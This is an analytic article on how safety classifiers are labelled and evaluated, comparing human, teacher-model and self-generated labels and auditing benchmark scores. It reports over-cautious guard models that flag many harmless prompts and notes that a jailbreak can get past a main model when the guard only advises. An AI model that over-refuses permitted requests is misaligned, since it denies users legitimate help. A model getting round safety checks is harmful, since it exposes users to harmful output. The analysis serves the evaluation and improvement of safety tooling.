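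Diverse panels are good at showing where people disagree. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a panel of 123 Americans, recruited to balance three age groups and four ethnic groups, who all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* fits a small set of readable rules to each person's ratings and compares them with rules fitted to experts' labels. Three kinds of disagreement stood out:

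- Some raters marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Clearer instructions should fix this.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy didn't settle whether that was enough.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions on harmful topics, another case that the policy left open.

Other differences followed age or education. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Keeping only the panel's majority label would hide such differences, so recruiting a diverse panel would then do little for the training labels.

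The paper suggests adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. Because its rules can only mark a text as unsafe, adding more would catch harms that the majority misses but also make the classifier more cautious. This couldn't fix the dialect problem, where the classifier needs to flag fewer texts.

### Over-cautious teachers

Chat companies often tune guard models to miss as little harm as possible, and a student that learns from such a guard will learn its false alarms too. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* reports how several possible teachers did on one collection of harmful and harmless inputs:

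| Model | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96.1% | 57.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| WildGuard | 89.1% | 91.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 95.4% |

Llama Guard 3 caught seven percentage points more of the harmful inputs than WildGuard, but it also flagged 43 percent of the harmless ones. The paper lists all 1,725 WildGuardTest items as harmless, although some of them are harmful, so a few of these flags may have been correct. Mislabelled items can't explain most of the gap, because WildGuard and Granite Guardian each flagged only about 8 percent of the same inputs.

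The result also depends heavily on the test. In da Cruz Filho and colleagues' experiments, the same Llama Guard model flagged only 4.8 percent of harmless prompts. A developer should therefore measure a teacher's false alarms on the deployer's traffic before using its labels.

Training itself can also make a classifier overcautious. The classifier in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* learned from labels in existing datasets and from explanations of those labels written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. After heavy training of this kind, it flagged harmless inputs more often. The researchers corrected this with reinforcement learning, in which another model rewarded the classifier only if its label was right and its explanation agreed with the label. The final version passed 95.1 percent of harmless inputs and caught 86.0 percent of harmful ones.

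### A teacher with another company's policy

A teacher model can apply its own policy perfectly and still produce labels that are wrong for the deployer. For a company that sells writing software, a novelist who asks how a character might poison her husband is an ordinary customer. Llama Guard's criminal-planning rule has no exemption for fiction, so a teacher that follows it may mark thousands of questions like this as harmful.

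*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* proposes letting the main model decide whether to refuse. When the classifier detects a risk, it adds a warning and a short explanation to the user's prompt instead of blocking it, and the main model answers under its own developer's rules. This avoids many unnecessary refusals, but if a jailbreak works on the main model despite the warning, no separate check stops the reply.

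Policy mismatch is probably the easiest of the teacher's systematic errors to fix, as long as the developer notices it, because the developer can change the teacher's instructions. When researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons or drugs as safe, its labels changed as intended. The teacher's labels will still miss any exception that nobody wrote down.

### Patterns that stand in for harm

A classifier can also learn the style of a dataset's harmful examples instead of what makes them harmful. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, a quarter of the training data is disguised harmful requests from one collection, WildJailbreak, while much of the harmless data comes from exam questions, trivia and mathematics problems. A classifier could separate most of these by treating elaborate role-play as harmful and short factual questions as harmless. It would then probably flag a novelist who asks for an elaborate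 but harmless role-play.

The researchers saw a sign of this when they took the harmless examples for reinforcement learning from the same datasets as the earlier training. The classifier earned almost perfect rewards but became worse at recognising harmless inputs in the test, so they required some harmless datasets that it had not seen before.

Generated replies also contain patterns. In two guard datasets, refusal wording and harmless labels almost always occur together. Developers can check whether a classifier has learned such a pattern by testing it on examples that have the usual wording or the usual label, but not both.

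Dialect can mislead models just as it misleads people. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4 percent less accurately on African American Language than on mainstream English. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion recognition, one popular model wrongly detected anger in 25 percent of tweets in general American English and 60 percent of those in African American English. African American speakers of the dialect supplied the reference labels for the dialect tweets. *Not Safe for All* (2026) describes a similar penalty in the text filters of image generators across five English dialects.

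Newer models have this problem in other languages too. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, including two current multilingual guard models, on pairs of harmful and harmless texts with similar wording in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling the texts apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Using a teacher model instead of crowd workers may therefore just swap their biases for its own.

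### The sun-poem test

A model that labels its own data has no teacher's policy to copy, but it still has to work out which distinction the developer wants. Wen and colleagues, who proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM), built a test in which this was impossible. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, with the word "sun" in only one poem of each pair. In the reference labels, that poem was always the better one, but the instructions asked only which poem was better.

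Wen and colleagues ran ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of poems, where the researchers' labels favoured poems about the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing. The model's existing criteria for a good poem did not include the sun, so ICM could find labels that fitted those criteria without matching the researchers' labels.

A human annotator can ask what "better" means, and a few labelled pairs would probably have revealed the answer, so the test seems fair even if a human with the same instructions would also have failed. It is most relevant to a company whose policy contains a rule that no outsider would guess.

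### Civil Comments and competing features

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which the instructions do name the right concept but the data contains a more noticeable one. They compared several ways of getting labels from pretrained Llama 3.1 models without correct labels for the task. These included bootstrapped prompting, which they ran instead of ICM because ICM needs much more compute. They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) and a related probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a model's activations for "true" and "false" versions of a statement differ most.

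One experiment used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites with labels for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other features. The researchers paired each comment with a claim, either "This comment is toxic" or "This comment is sexually explicit", and the model had to judge whether the claim was true. Only one of the claims is true of many comments, such as an insult about a politician's intelligence, which is toxic, or a frank sentence about sexual health, which may be only sexually explicit.

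The methods did well when prompted to label toxicity. When prompted to label sexual explicitness, however, all of them except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Toxicity was apparently so prominent in the models' representations that most methods found it regardless of the prompt.

The same thing happened with LIAR, a collection of political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the task was to label whether a statement was factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched its political leaning more closely than its accuracy. Bootstrapped prompting also failed here, so its success on Civil Comments doesn't make it a reliable solution.

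A third dataset varied how noticeable the distraction was. The model had to choose which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. Saying that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how strongly the model represents the distracting feature.

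### When almost every example has the same label

Canavan and colleagues tested self-labelling on unbalanced data by training probes on mathematics solutions and varying the proportion of correct ones from 0 to 100 percent. A deployed guard also receives unbalanced data, because most messages are safe.

CCS and PCA should fail when the solutions are all correct or all wrong. Each solution comes in two versions, one that calls it true and one that calls it false. Before training, the software subtracts the average activations of all the "true" versions from those of each "true" version, and does the same for the "false" versions, which removes the trivial difference between the two words. But if every solution is wrong, every "true" version is a false statement and every "false" version is an accurate one, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between truth and falsehood.

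CCS and PCA did about as well as on balanced data, or better, when every solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was correct. Results on a second dataset give little reason to think a developer could exploit this asymmetry by having the model judge the claim "this prompt is harmful", which is usually false. In that dataset, the model had to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. The prompt asked whether each sequence was suspicious, and the answer was usually "no".

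The researchers measured performance on this dataset with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. A score of 0.5 is chance. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on those sequences scored above 0.75.

### Confidence on questions of value

The third challenge tested whether a method can identify questions with no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims, such as a statement that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and the political claims scores in between.

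They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, Var is their variance, and μ is their average. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 4, the political scores have a variance of 0.4, and the averages are equal, relative confidence is 2 / 2.2, or 91 percent. If the variances are also equal, it is 50 percent.

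Every method without correct labels for the task scored below 60 percent, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that some methods learned to separate mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

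Mixing school mathematics with political opinions is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and a deployed guard would rarely see such a sharp contrast. But contested prompts are common in safety data, and a developer who trains only on confident pseudo-labels expects the confidence filter to exclude them. If the model is as confident about contested questions as about factual ones, its opinions will pass the filter and become training labels.

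### How far ensembles and easy labelled data helped

Canavan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was ensembling, which combines 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some have found the right concept. In one version, the software adds probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current group on at least half the examples. The weakness is that the consensus will detect toxicity if most of the probes do.

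The second remedy was to train a probe on correctly labelled easy examples, which were simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe might then also distinguish true from false statements on the harder task. The researchers also combined the two remedies by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy examples. Under their formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these examples gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. Another version added the easy examples to CCS's training.

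Easy labelled data helped most with the malicious commands. The probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it was not trained on the commands. Only ensembles of PCA probes followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning on LIAR, but they still followed toxicity on Civil Comments. Relative confidence stayed below 60 percent whether the two remedies were used alone or together.

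These experiments didn't test fine-tuning a model on its own labels, and the Llama models date from 2024. But they gave the unsupervised probes an advantage, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true". A developer without labels couldn't do that. Such a developer also couldn't see that a method had found the wrong concept, so the failure might go unnoticed until the classifier was in use.

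### Pointing the model to a custom policy

Self-labelling is most likely to go wrong on a company's own rules. Suppose a bank doesn't want its chatbot to give personal investment advice. A model that labels by toxicity would allow "Which of your funds should I put my savings in?", which is polite and harmless in the ordinary sense but asks for forbidden advice. It would flag "Your fees are a disgrace, you thieves", which is rude but breaks no rule. Pretraining gives the model little reason to treat the bank's rule as the most important difference between the two messages.

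Advocates of self-labelling can reply that the developer should tell the model the rule. The sun-poem test withheld it, which nobody would do in a real project. Zhang and colleagues' SelfGrader, for instance, began blocking most medical exam questions once its prompt included examples that treated medical advice as forbidden. A few examples were evidently enough to make the model apply a rule it would not have applied by itself.

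The Civil Comments results weaken this reply, because there the prompt did name the right concept and most methods still found toxicity. But that prompt was a single sentence, the pretrained models had not learned to follow instructions, and most of the methods read internal activations instead of the model's answers. SelfGrader used chat models, and its examples showed how to apply the rule. Written policies and examples are therefore more likely to work with a chat model that answers directly than with an unsupervised probe. None of these studies tested whether a detailed policy would have helped the probes find the right concept.

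The developer can use a small number of human labels to check whether the classifier follows the bank's policy or has learned toxicity instead. The labelled messages should include polite requests for investment advice and rude messages that break no rule. On 100 such messages, a classifier that follows the policy should get most right, while one that has learned toxicity will get nearly all wrong. With an ordinary random sample, the developer could miss the difference, because the bank's rule and a general idea of harm give the same answer on most messages.

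## Who labels the test set

If a teacher model labels both the training data and the test set, the student gets credit for repeating the teacher's mistakes. The student's score then measures agreement with the teacher, so the student can score higher than a classifier that applies the policy better.

In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, the teacher is wrong on 80, or 8 percent. Its student repeats 70 of those mistakes and makes 30 others. Another classifier, trained on independent labels, repeats only 10 of the teacher's mistakes and makes 50 others.

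| | Wrong answers | Score on independent, correct labels | Disagreements with the teacher | Score on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80 | 92% | 0 | 100% |
| Student | 100 | 90% | 40 | 96% |
| Rival | 60 | 94% | 120 | 88% |

On a test set labeled by the teacher, the student scores eight points higher than a rival that is really four points better. Of the rival's 120 apparent errors, 70 are prompts that the rival got right and the teacher got wrong. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the teacher would make the same kinds of mistakes on the extra prompts. Human labels can cause the same problem if one team of annotators labels both the training data and the test set.

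### Keeping the teacher out of the test

In their August 2026 distillation recipe, da Cruz Filho and colleagues barred teacher models from labelling the test set. Llama Guard labelled only the training prompts, and the gold test labels came from the benchmarks. Otherwise, they point out, every score would measure agreement with the teacher.

The rule doesn't remove all of the teacher's influence. The researchers chose Llama Guard 3 8B because it scored best on the same gold benchmark, so its score there may be slightly inflated. The 600 harmless test prompts also came from datasets used for training, so the students had already trained on similar text.

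No one compared the gold labels with human judgement after the researchers converted them to seven categories, either. The paper argues that a systematic conversion error would affect every model alike and leave their order unchanged. That holds only if all the models are equally likely to be right on the affected prompts. A model that makes the same mistake as the conversion would be marked correct.

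*PolyGuard* (2025) used GPT-4o to label which prompts were unsafe in two multilingual test sets, XSafety and MultiJail, because both contain some innocuous prompts that might still lead a chatbot to write something harmful. GPT-4o labelled the prompts twice, once with Llama Guard 3's instructions and once with those of Aegis 1.0. Comparing the two versions can show how much a score depends on the policy, but both may contain GPT-4o's mistakes.

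### HaloGuard's constitution and corrected scores

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July paper from the company Astroware AI, disputes the labels in public benchmarks. HaloGuard is a pair of open prompt classifiers with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its training examples come from a written constitution, as with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. HaloGuard's constitution has 46 files, 29 on kinds of harm and 17 on ordinary harmless subjects, divided into 2,940 subcategories.

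For each harmful subcategory, the constitution lists the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. The arson entry, for example, includes the fact that "accelerant" and "pour pattern" also appear in fire investigators' reports. A language model writes pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, with the same topic and similar vocabulary, so that only the intent separates them. Of the 1.26 million prompts in the finished dataset, 35 percent are harmful, 48 percent are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17 percent are plainly harmless.

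The two models averaged F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 on seven public tests. Reviewers, whom the paper does not identify, then checked 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent errors against HaloGuard's own constitution. They attributed 731 to the benchmark and 648 to the classifier, and left 41 undecided. They judged the benchmark wrong on 77 percent of the prompts that it had labeled harmful and HaloGuard had not, but on only 3 percent of HaloGuard's apparent false alarms.

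| Model | F1, raw → corrected | False positive rate, raw → corrected | Harmful prompts missed, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 90.9 → 95.3 | 4.3% → 3.2% | 9.5% → 3.1% |
| HaloGuard 4B | 92.1 → 95.9 | 3.5% → 2.6% | 9.6% → 3.4% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the larger model's raw error rates as 4.7 and 7.7 percent. The corrected false positive rates are also hard to explain. According to the paper, they fell because reviewers relabelled some missed prompts as safe, which enlarged the pool of safe prompts while the number of false alarms hardly changed. For the smaller model's rate to fall from 4.3 to 3.2 percent this way, the pool would have to grow by about a third. The review's counts imply growth of roughly 6 percent at most, though averaging across benchmarks might account for some of the difference.

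Several of the published corrections are convincing. One benchmark prompt labelled harmful asked for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", and another asked for a plan for world domination. But the reviewers also decided that a question about stalking someone's Facebook photos was not harmful, because viewing public photos is legal. That question could reasonably count as harmful under a broader rule on harassment.

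Some of these "mislabels" may therefore reflect different policies. HaloGuard's developers treat a bare insult as safe because it doesn't ask the chatbot for anything harmful, whereas ToxicChat's annotators were labelling toxicity. *CourtGuard* (2026) also audited ToxicChat and attributes its disputed labels to mismatched objectives and messy real conversations more than to isolated annotator errors. For example, ToxicChat has separate labels for toxicity and jailbreak attempts, and merging them into one verdict creates disagreements.

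### Why the correction could only raise the score

HaloGuard's reviewers looked only at apparent errors, so their verdicts could raise the classifier's score but not lower it. An error became a correct answer whenever they sided with the classifier over the benchmark. Even a reviewer who tossed a coin would have removed about half of the errors reviewed.

Suppose a classifier matches the benchmark's label on 900 of 1,000 prompts. Reviewers check the other 100 and find that the label is wrong on 30, which raises the classifier's measured accuracy from 90 to 93 percent. But if the classifier and the label are both wrong on 40 of the 900 unchecked prompts, the true accuracy is (900 − 40 + 30)/1,000, or 89 percent. In that case, the correction moves the score further from the true accuracy.

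The paper calls its corrected scores a conservative lower bound because the reviewers didn't check every error. In one of the two rounds of testing, they checked 74 percent of the misses and 63 percent of the false alarms. Checking the rest could only have raised the scores, and would still have left out the cases where HaloGuard and the benchmark label are both wrong.

The corrected scores also can't be compared with other classifiers' raw scores, because another classifier that passed the world-domination prompt should get the same credit for it as HaloGuard. The paper's main comparison avoids this problem by using raw scores for every model.

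A fair audit would draw a random sample from the whole test set, including prompts where the classifier and the benchmark agree. At least two reviewers would label each prompt independently under the benchmark's own policy, without seeing the existing label or any classifier's output. The researchers would then rescore every classifier on the corrected labels. To save money, they could check all 100 disagreements in the example and a random 225 of the 900 agreements. They would expect to find about 10 of the 40 shared mistakes, and could multiply the number they found by four to estimate the total.

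The audit in *ATBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, comes closer to this standard. Five reviewers checked all 1,000 records and changed five verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. The reviewers belonged to the research team and appear to have started from the existing labels, so they may have accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves.

### What 128 checked items can establish

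*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* introduces GuardSet, a dataset of more than 208,000 items that takes its labels from over 55 public datasets. Two students reviewed 128 items, and one agreed with every label while the other agreed with all but one.

If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 128 random items is (1 − *e*)^128. This equals 5 percent when *e* is 2.3 percent. Finding no errors therefore rules out an error rate above 2.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the whole dataset could still contain about 4,800 wrong labels. One error in 128 raises the limit to about 3.7 percent. To bring the limit below 0.5 percent, a reviewer would need to check about 600 items and find no errors.

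These limits apply to the dataset as a whole and are little guide to its smaller parts. Privacy prompts make up about 2 percent of the training data, so a random sample of 128 would contain two or three. Even if a third of the privacy labels were wrong, the sample would have about a 42 percent chance of containing none of the wrong ones. A sample of the whole dataset would also include only about one item from WildGuardTest, whose harmful prompts the paper lists as harmless.

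The students almost certainly saw each label before deciding whether they agreed with it, because they also had to judge whether the explanation matched the label. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had chosen the same labels independently.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) checked the labels on 150 items from six benchmarks using two models rather than human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the items without seeing the labels, and their Cohen's kappas with the labels were 0.89 and 0.87. Because half the items were harmful, these kappas mean each model disagreed with roughly eight to ten labels. The two models agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.92. They may have found real errors in the labels or made some of the same mistakes, and people would have to read the disputed items to find out.

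### The same classifiers in a different order

Even independent, careful labels can favour one classifier, because benchmarks follow different policies. The table shows how four guards rank, out of seven, by the F1 on prompts reported in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The ranking leaves out Qwen's own guards.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Aegis | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
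| ShieldGemma 9B | 1st | 5th | 5th | 7th |
| NemoGuard 8B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 5th | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| WildGuard 7B | 7th | 4th | 2nd | 1st |

WildGuard ranks last on OpenAI's test and first on the one its own developers built, while ShieldGemma's rankings on the same two tests are the reverse. The Qwen team found that WildGuard matches the strict Aegis labels well but flags too much content by OpenAI's more permissive standard.

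Benchmarks differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label replies. The Qwen team suspect that some benchmarks label a borderline prompt safe because the chatbot may answer it safely, while others label it harmful so that it can be blocked before the chatbot answers. The novelist's question about poisoning would be safe under the first approach and harmful under the second.

Giving a classifier a policy at run time doesn't solve this problem if the test labels stay the same. Artificial Analysis wrote a single broad policy for guards that accept a policy and used it on three test sets that other people had labelled under different rules, so a guard could follow the policy perfectly and still lose points.

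Tests of chat models show a similar effect. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, scored the same replies from 13 models using five benchmarks' scoring methods. On one set of forbidden questions, the benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, marked 97 percent of replies unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, marked about 12 percent unsafe. Across all conditions, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one finance model's rank varied by nine positions.

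### Checks before trusting a comparison

- Find out who labelled the test and whether they also labelled any classifier's training data. A different model from the same family may share the teacher's mistakes.
- Look for shared sources. The HaloGuard paper presents PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test built from WildGuardMix, as entirely unfamiliar to its classifiers. Yet the developers used 49,550 WildGuard records as patterns and difficult examples for their training data.
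- Ask who chose the settings, and on which labels. Qwen3Guard's largest version averages 90.0 on English prompts if the better mode is chosen separately for each benchmark, but strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode 86.3. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) lists a different decision threshold for each benchmark, such as 20 for HarmBench prompts and 65 for OpenAI Moderation. A deployer has no test labels from which to choose the best setting for each new message.
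- Check whether a poor score comes from the threshold. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a small model rated the unsafe scene higher in 88 percent of 600 pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40 percent. A better threshold could recover part of that gap.
- Look at false alarms and misses separately. On the balanced tests that Hu assembled, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of harmful ones.
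- Compare the lead with the variation between runs. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports a standard deviation in F1 on Aegis 2.0 of 0.5 points for WildGuard and 5.3 for ShieldGemma. A two-point lead over ShieldGemma in a single run means very little.
- Test the candidates on the deployer's own traffic, with people labelling it blind under the deployer's own policy. A few hundred random messages will give a fairly good estimate of the false alarm rate, but finding enough harmful ones takes more work. If 7 percent are harmful, 300 messages will contain about 21. A classifier that catches 17 of those could have a true catch rate anywhere from 58 to 95 percent.

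## Experiments that compare the label sources directly

No published experiment appears to have compared human, teacher-model and self-generated labels by training the same safety classifier on the same prompts. Researchers have compared two of the three sources on safety or hate speech data, and all three on related tasks such as choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

### Human labels in place of WildGuardMix labels

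One controlled comparison uses a safety classifier for chatbot prompts. Ferrao and colleagues took the borderline prompts that students had relabelled for AIMS and trained a classifier on either the original WildGuardMix labels or the students' labels. They kept the prompts, teacher, student model and training procedure the same. Mean F1 on held-out tests was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. Adding the students' written intents raised it to 0.822.

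The researchers showed the teacher model each of these labels and had it write an explanation that led to that answer, so the teacher didn't choose any of the labels. The model being trained then learned to reproduce the explanations. The experiment therefore compares labels from student annotators with those from WildGuardMix's mixture of sources.

The gain of 1.1 points is small given that the students changed 27.5 percent of the labels. The changes were all on borderline prompts, so they may have made little difference on ordinary test prompts. The gain could also be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for another classifier in the same paper extended about 1.2 points either side of its score.

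The final score of 0.822 matches the main result for a Gemma-3-12B student, which scored 0.802 before training. If Gemma was also the student in this comparison, training on the original labels for these hard prompts did not improve its score.

The written intents seem to have helped more than the labels. In a separate test on two validation sets, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.631 when prompted for a label alone. Fine-tuning on the human labels raised this to 0.668, and fine-tuning on intents and labels together raised it to 0.750. Part of the improvement to 0.750 came from writing an intent before the label, because the model scored 0.670 when prompted to do this without fine-tuning.

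The evidence that people have to write the intents is weaker. Training with an intent beat training without one in nine of the 12 teacher-student pairings. Human-written intents did best in six of those nine, and teacher-written intents did best in the other three.

### Scores of finished guard models

Comparing existing guard models is easier than running a direct experiment, but it doesn't reliably show whether training on human labels leads to higher scores. The AIMS results below show why. Rows 1–4 use the same base model, and rows 2–4 also use the same human-labelled dataset.

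| Classifier | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | Average F1 on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no safety training | 0.762 | 0.516 | 0.749 |
| Fine-tuned on AIMS | 0.856 | 0.664 | 0.792 |
| Reinforcement learning on AIMS, rewarding correct labels | 0.871 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning on AIMS, rewarding correct labels and intents | 0.863 | 0.743 | 0.836 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.888 | 0.652 | 0.804 |

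WildGuard, whose training labels came mostly from models, scored 0.804. This result favors model labels when compared with the fine-tuned AIMS model (0.792), but human labels when compared with the best AIMS model (0.836). The 4.4-point difference between the two AIMS models comes from the training method and is four times the gain from replacing the labels.

WildGuard also started from a different base model and was trained on 86,759 items, while AIMS has only 1,275 prompts. The base model can matter more than any safety dataset. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.815 with only a prompt, higher than all six dedicated guards that Ferrao and colleagues tested.

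Choosing which run to report can also raise the score more than changing the labels does. For one training method, the researchers made ten versions of the training data, trained a model on each, and reported the one that did best on validation data. That model averaged 0.812 on the five tests, while the average across all ten was 0.795.

### German comments about immigrants

The most informative comparison of crowd workers with a current teacher model comes from research on hate speech. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in TikTok comments on the accounts of German political parties. This task is close to safety classification, but it covers only one kind of harm, and the comments are addressed to other people, so they don't include requests disguised to get past a chatbot.

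Six crowd workers answered two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were "yes". GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B answered the same questions. The researchers trained each of four small language models ten times on each set of labels, and tested them on comments that several workers had labelled. The table shows macro-F1 over the hostile and non-hostile classes, averaged across the four models.

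| Source of training labels | 530 random comments | 3,800 comments | 24,774 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.691 | 0.732 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.704 | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.735 |

With 3,800 comments, three of the four classifiers scored within 0.004 of their human-label results when trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and the fourth scored 0.034 higher. All four scored lower with Qwen3.5's labels than with human labels. When trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the full collection, three classifiers scored higher than they did with the 3,800 human labels, but the other scored 0.718, compared with 0.740 with human labels. The 3,800 human labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled the full collection for $28.

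The crowd labels were at a disadvantage because each training comment had only one worker's label, and the workers agreed with each other only moderately (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.47). A majority vote of three workers might have produced a better classifier, but it would have tripled the cost of labelling. On the other hand, the same six workers supplied the test labels, which should favour a classifier trained on their labels. An independent expert relabelled 120 of the test comments and agreed with the workers' majority label on 88.3 percent of them.

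The wording of the question mattered about as much as who answered it. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 one overall question instead of two, the classifiers trained on its 3,800 labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower, which put at least three of the four below their human-trained versions. Human annotators also had trouble with a single question, reaching a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.175 in a pilot that used one.

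Classifiers trained on the teachers' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2 to 14 percent of errors had a confidence above 90 percent, compared with 11 to 30 percent for GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39 percent for Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence comments to human reviewers will therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on the teachers' labels.

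The label source may not fully explain these results, because they compare 3,800 human labels with about 25,000 model labels. Random disagreement among crowd workers would also pull a classifier's probabilities towards the middle, as random label flips do.

Both teachers made the same error on comments about border control. GPT-5.2 labelled them "hostile" 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. This hardly affected the overall scores, but a deployed classifier trained on their labels could suppress ordinary arguments about border policy.

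### Experiments in which human labels did better

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found that a classifier for hate speech and offensive language in tweets did much better when trained on the dataset's original labels than on labels from a larger model. The classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model. Its macro-F1 was 75.2 with the original labels, 65.2 with labels from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 56.5 with labels from the 7-billion-parameter version. On film reviews, an easier task, training on either Qwen model's labels gave a score within one point of training on the original labels.

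Training was also less stable with the teachers' labels. Across five runs, 88.5 percent of the tweet predictions stayed the same with the original labels, compared with 47.4 percent with the smaller teacher's labels and 77.5 percent with the larger teacher's.

These are small models from 2024, and few developers would now choose them as teachers. The original labels also had an advantage because the test labels came from the same dataset. The tweets appear to be from a collection in which Sap and colleagues found a strong link between African American English and the label "offensive". A classifier trained on those labels would score higher on the test by repeating that bias.

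Lu and Smith also combined teacher and original labels. They prompted the larger teacher several times with different examples and used the original label wherever the teacher's answer changed. This raised macro-F1 on the tweets from 56.5 to 74.1, almost the score for the original labels. Replacing the teacher labels that had the highest entropy raised it only to 61.4. For this teacher, changing the examples was a much better way to find bad labels than measuring its uncertainty.

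Human labels had a smaller lead in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), which isn't about harmful text. Across four classifiers, training on 1,497 human labels gave a mean F1 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than training on the same number of teacher labels. Using all 11,451 of the teacher's labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Choosing the teacher and labelling the whole set cost less than $0.70, so a developer could easily afford to label more text or use a better teacher.

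### All three sources on neighbouring tasks

Wen and colleagues compared all three label sources, though not for a safety classifier. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on labels from people or an answer key, labels from GPT-4o, and labels that the Llama models produced themselves through internal coherence maximization (ICM).

| Task | Human or gold labels | GPT-4o labels | Self-generated labels |
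|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA: whether an answer is true | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K: whether a mathematics solution is correct | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Alpaca is the only row with ordinary human labels and the only one that involves harm. A model could still score well on it by recognising helpful replies, even if it were poor at judging safety. The training set had 2,048 pairs of replies, each labelled by one person, and the test set had 933 pairs, each labelled by the majority vote of four people.

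The 2.5-point lead of self-generated labels over human labels amounts to about 23 test pairs. The published margins of 0.5 to 0.7 points cover variation between training runs but not the choice of test pairs, which adds an uncertainty of about 3 points either way to each score. Because the models all answered the same pairs, the difference between their scores is less uncertain than the scores themselves, but it is still modest evidence. Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the official code.

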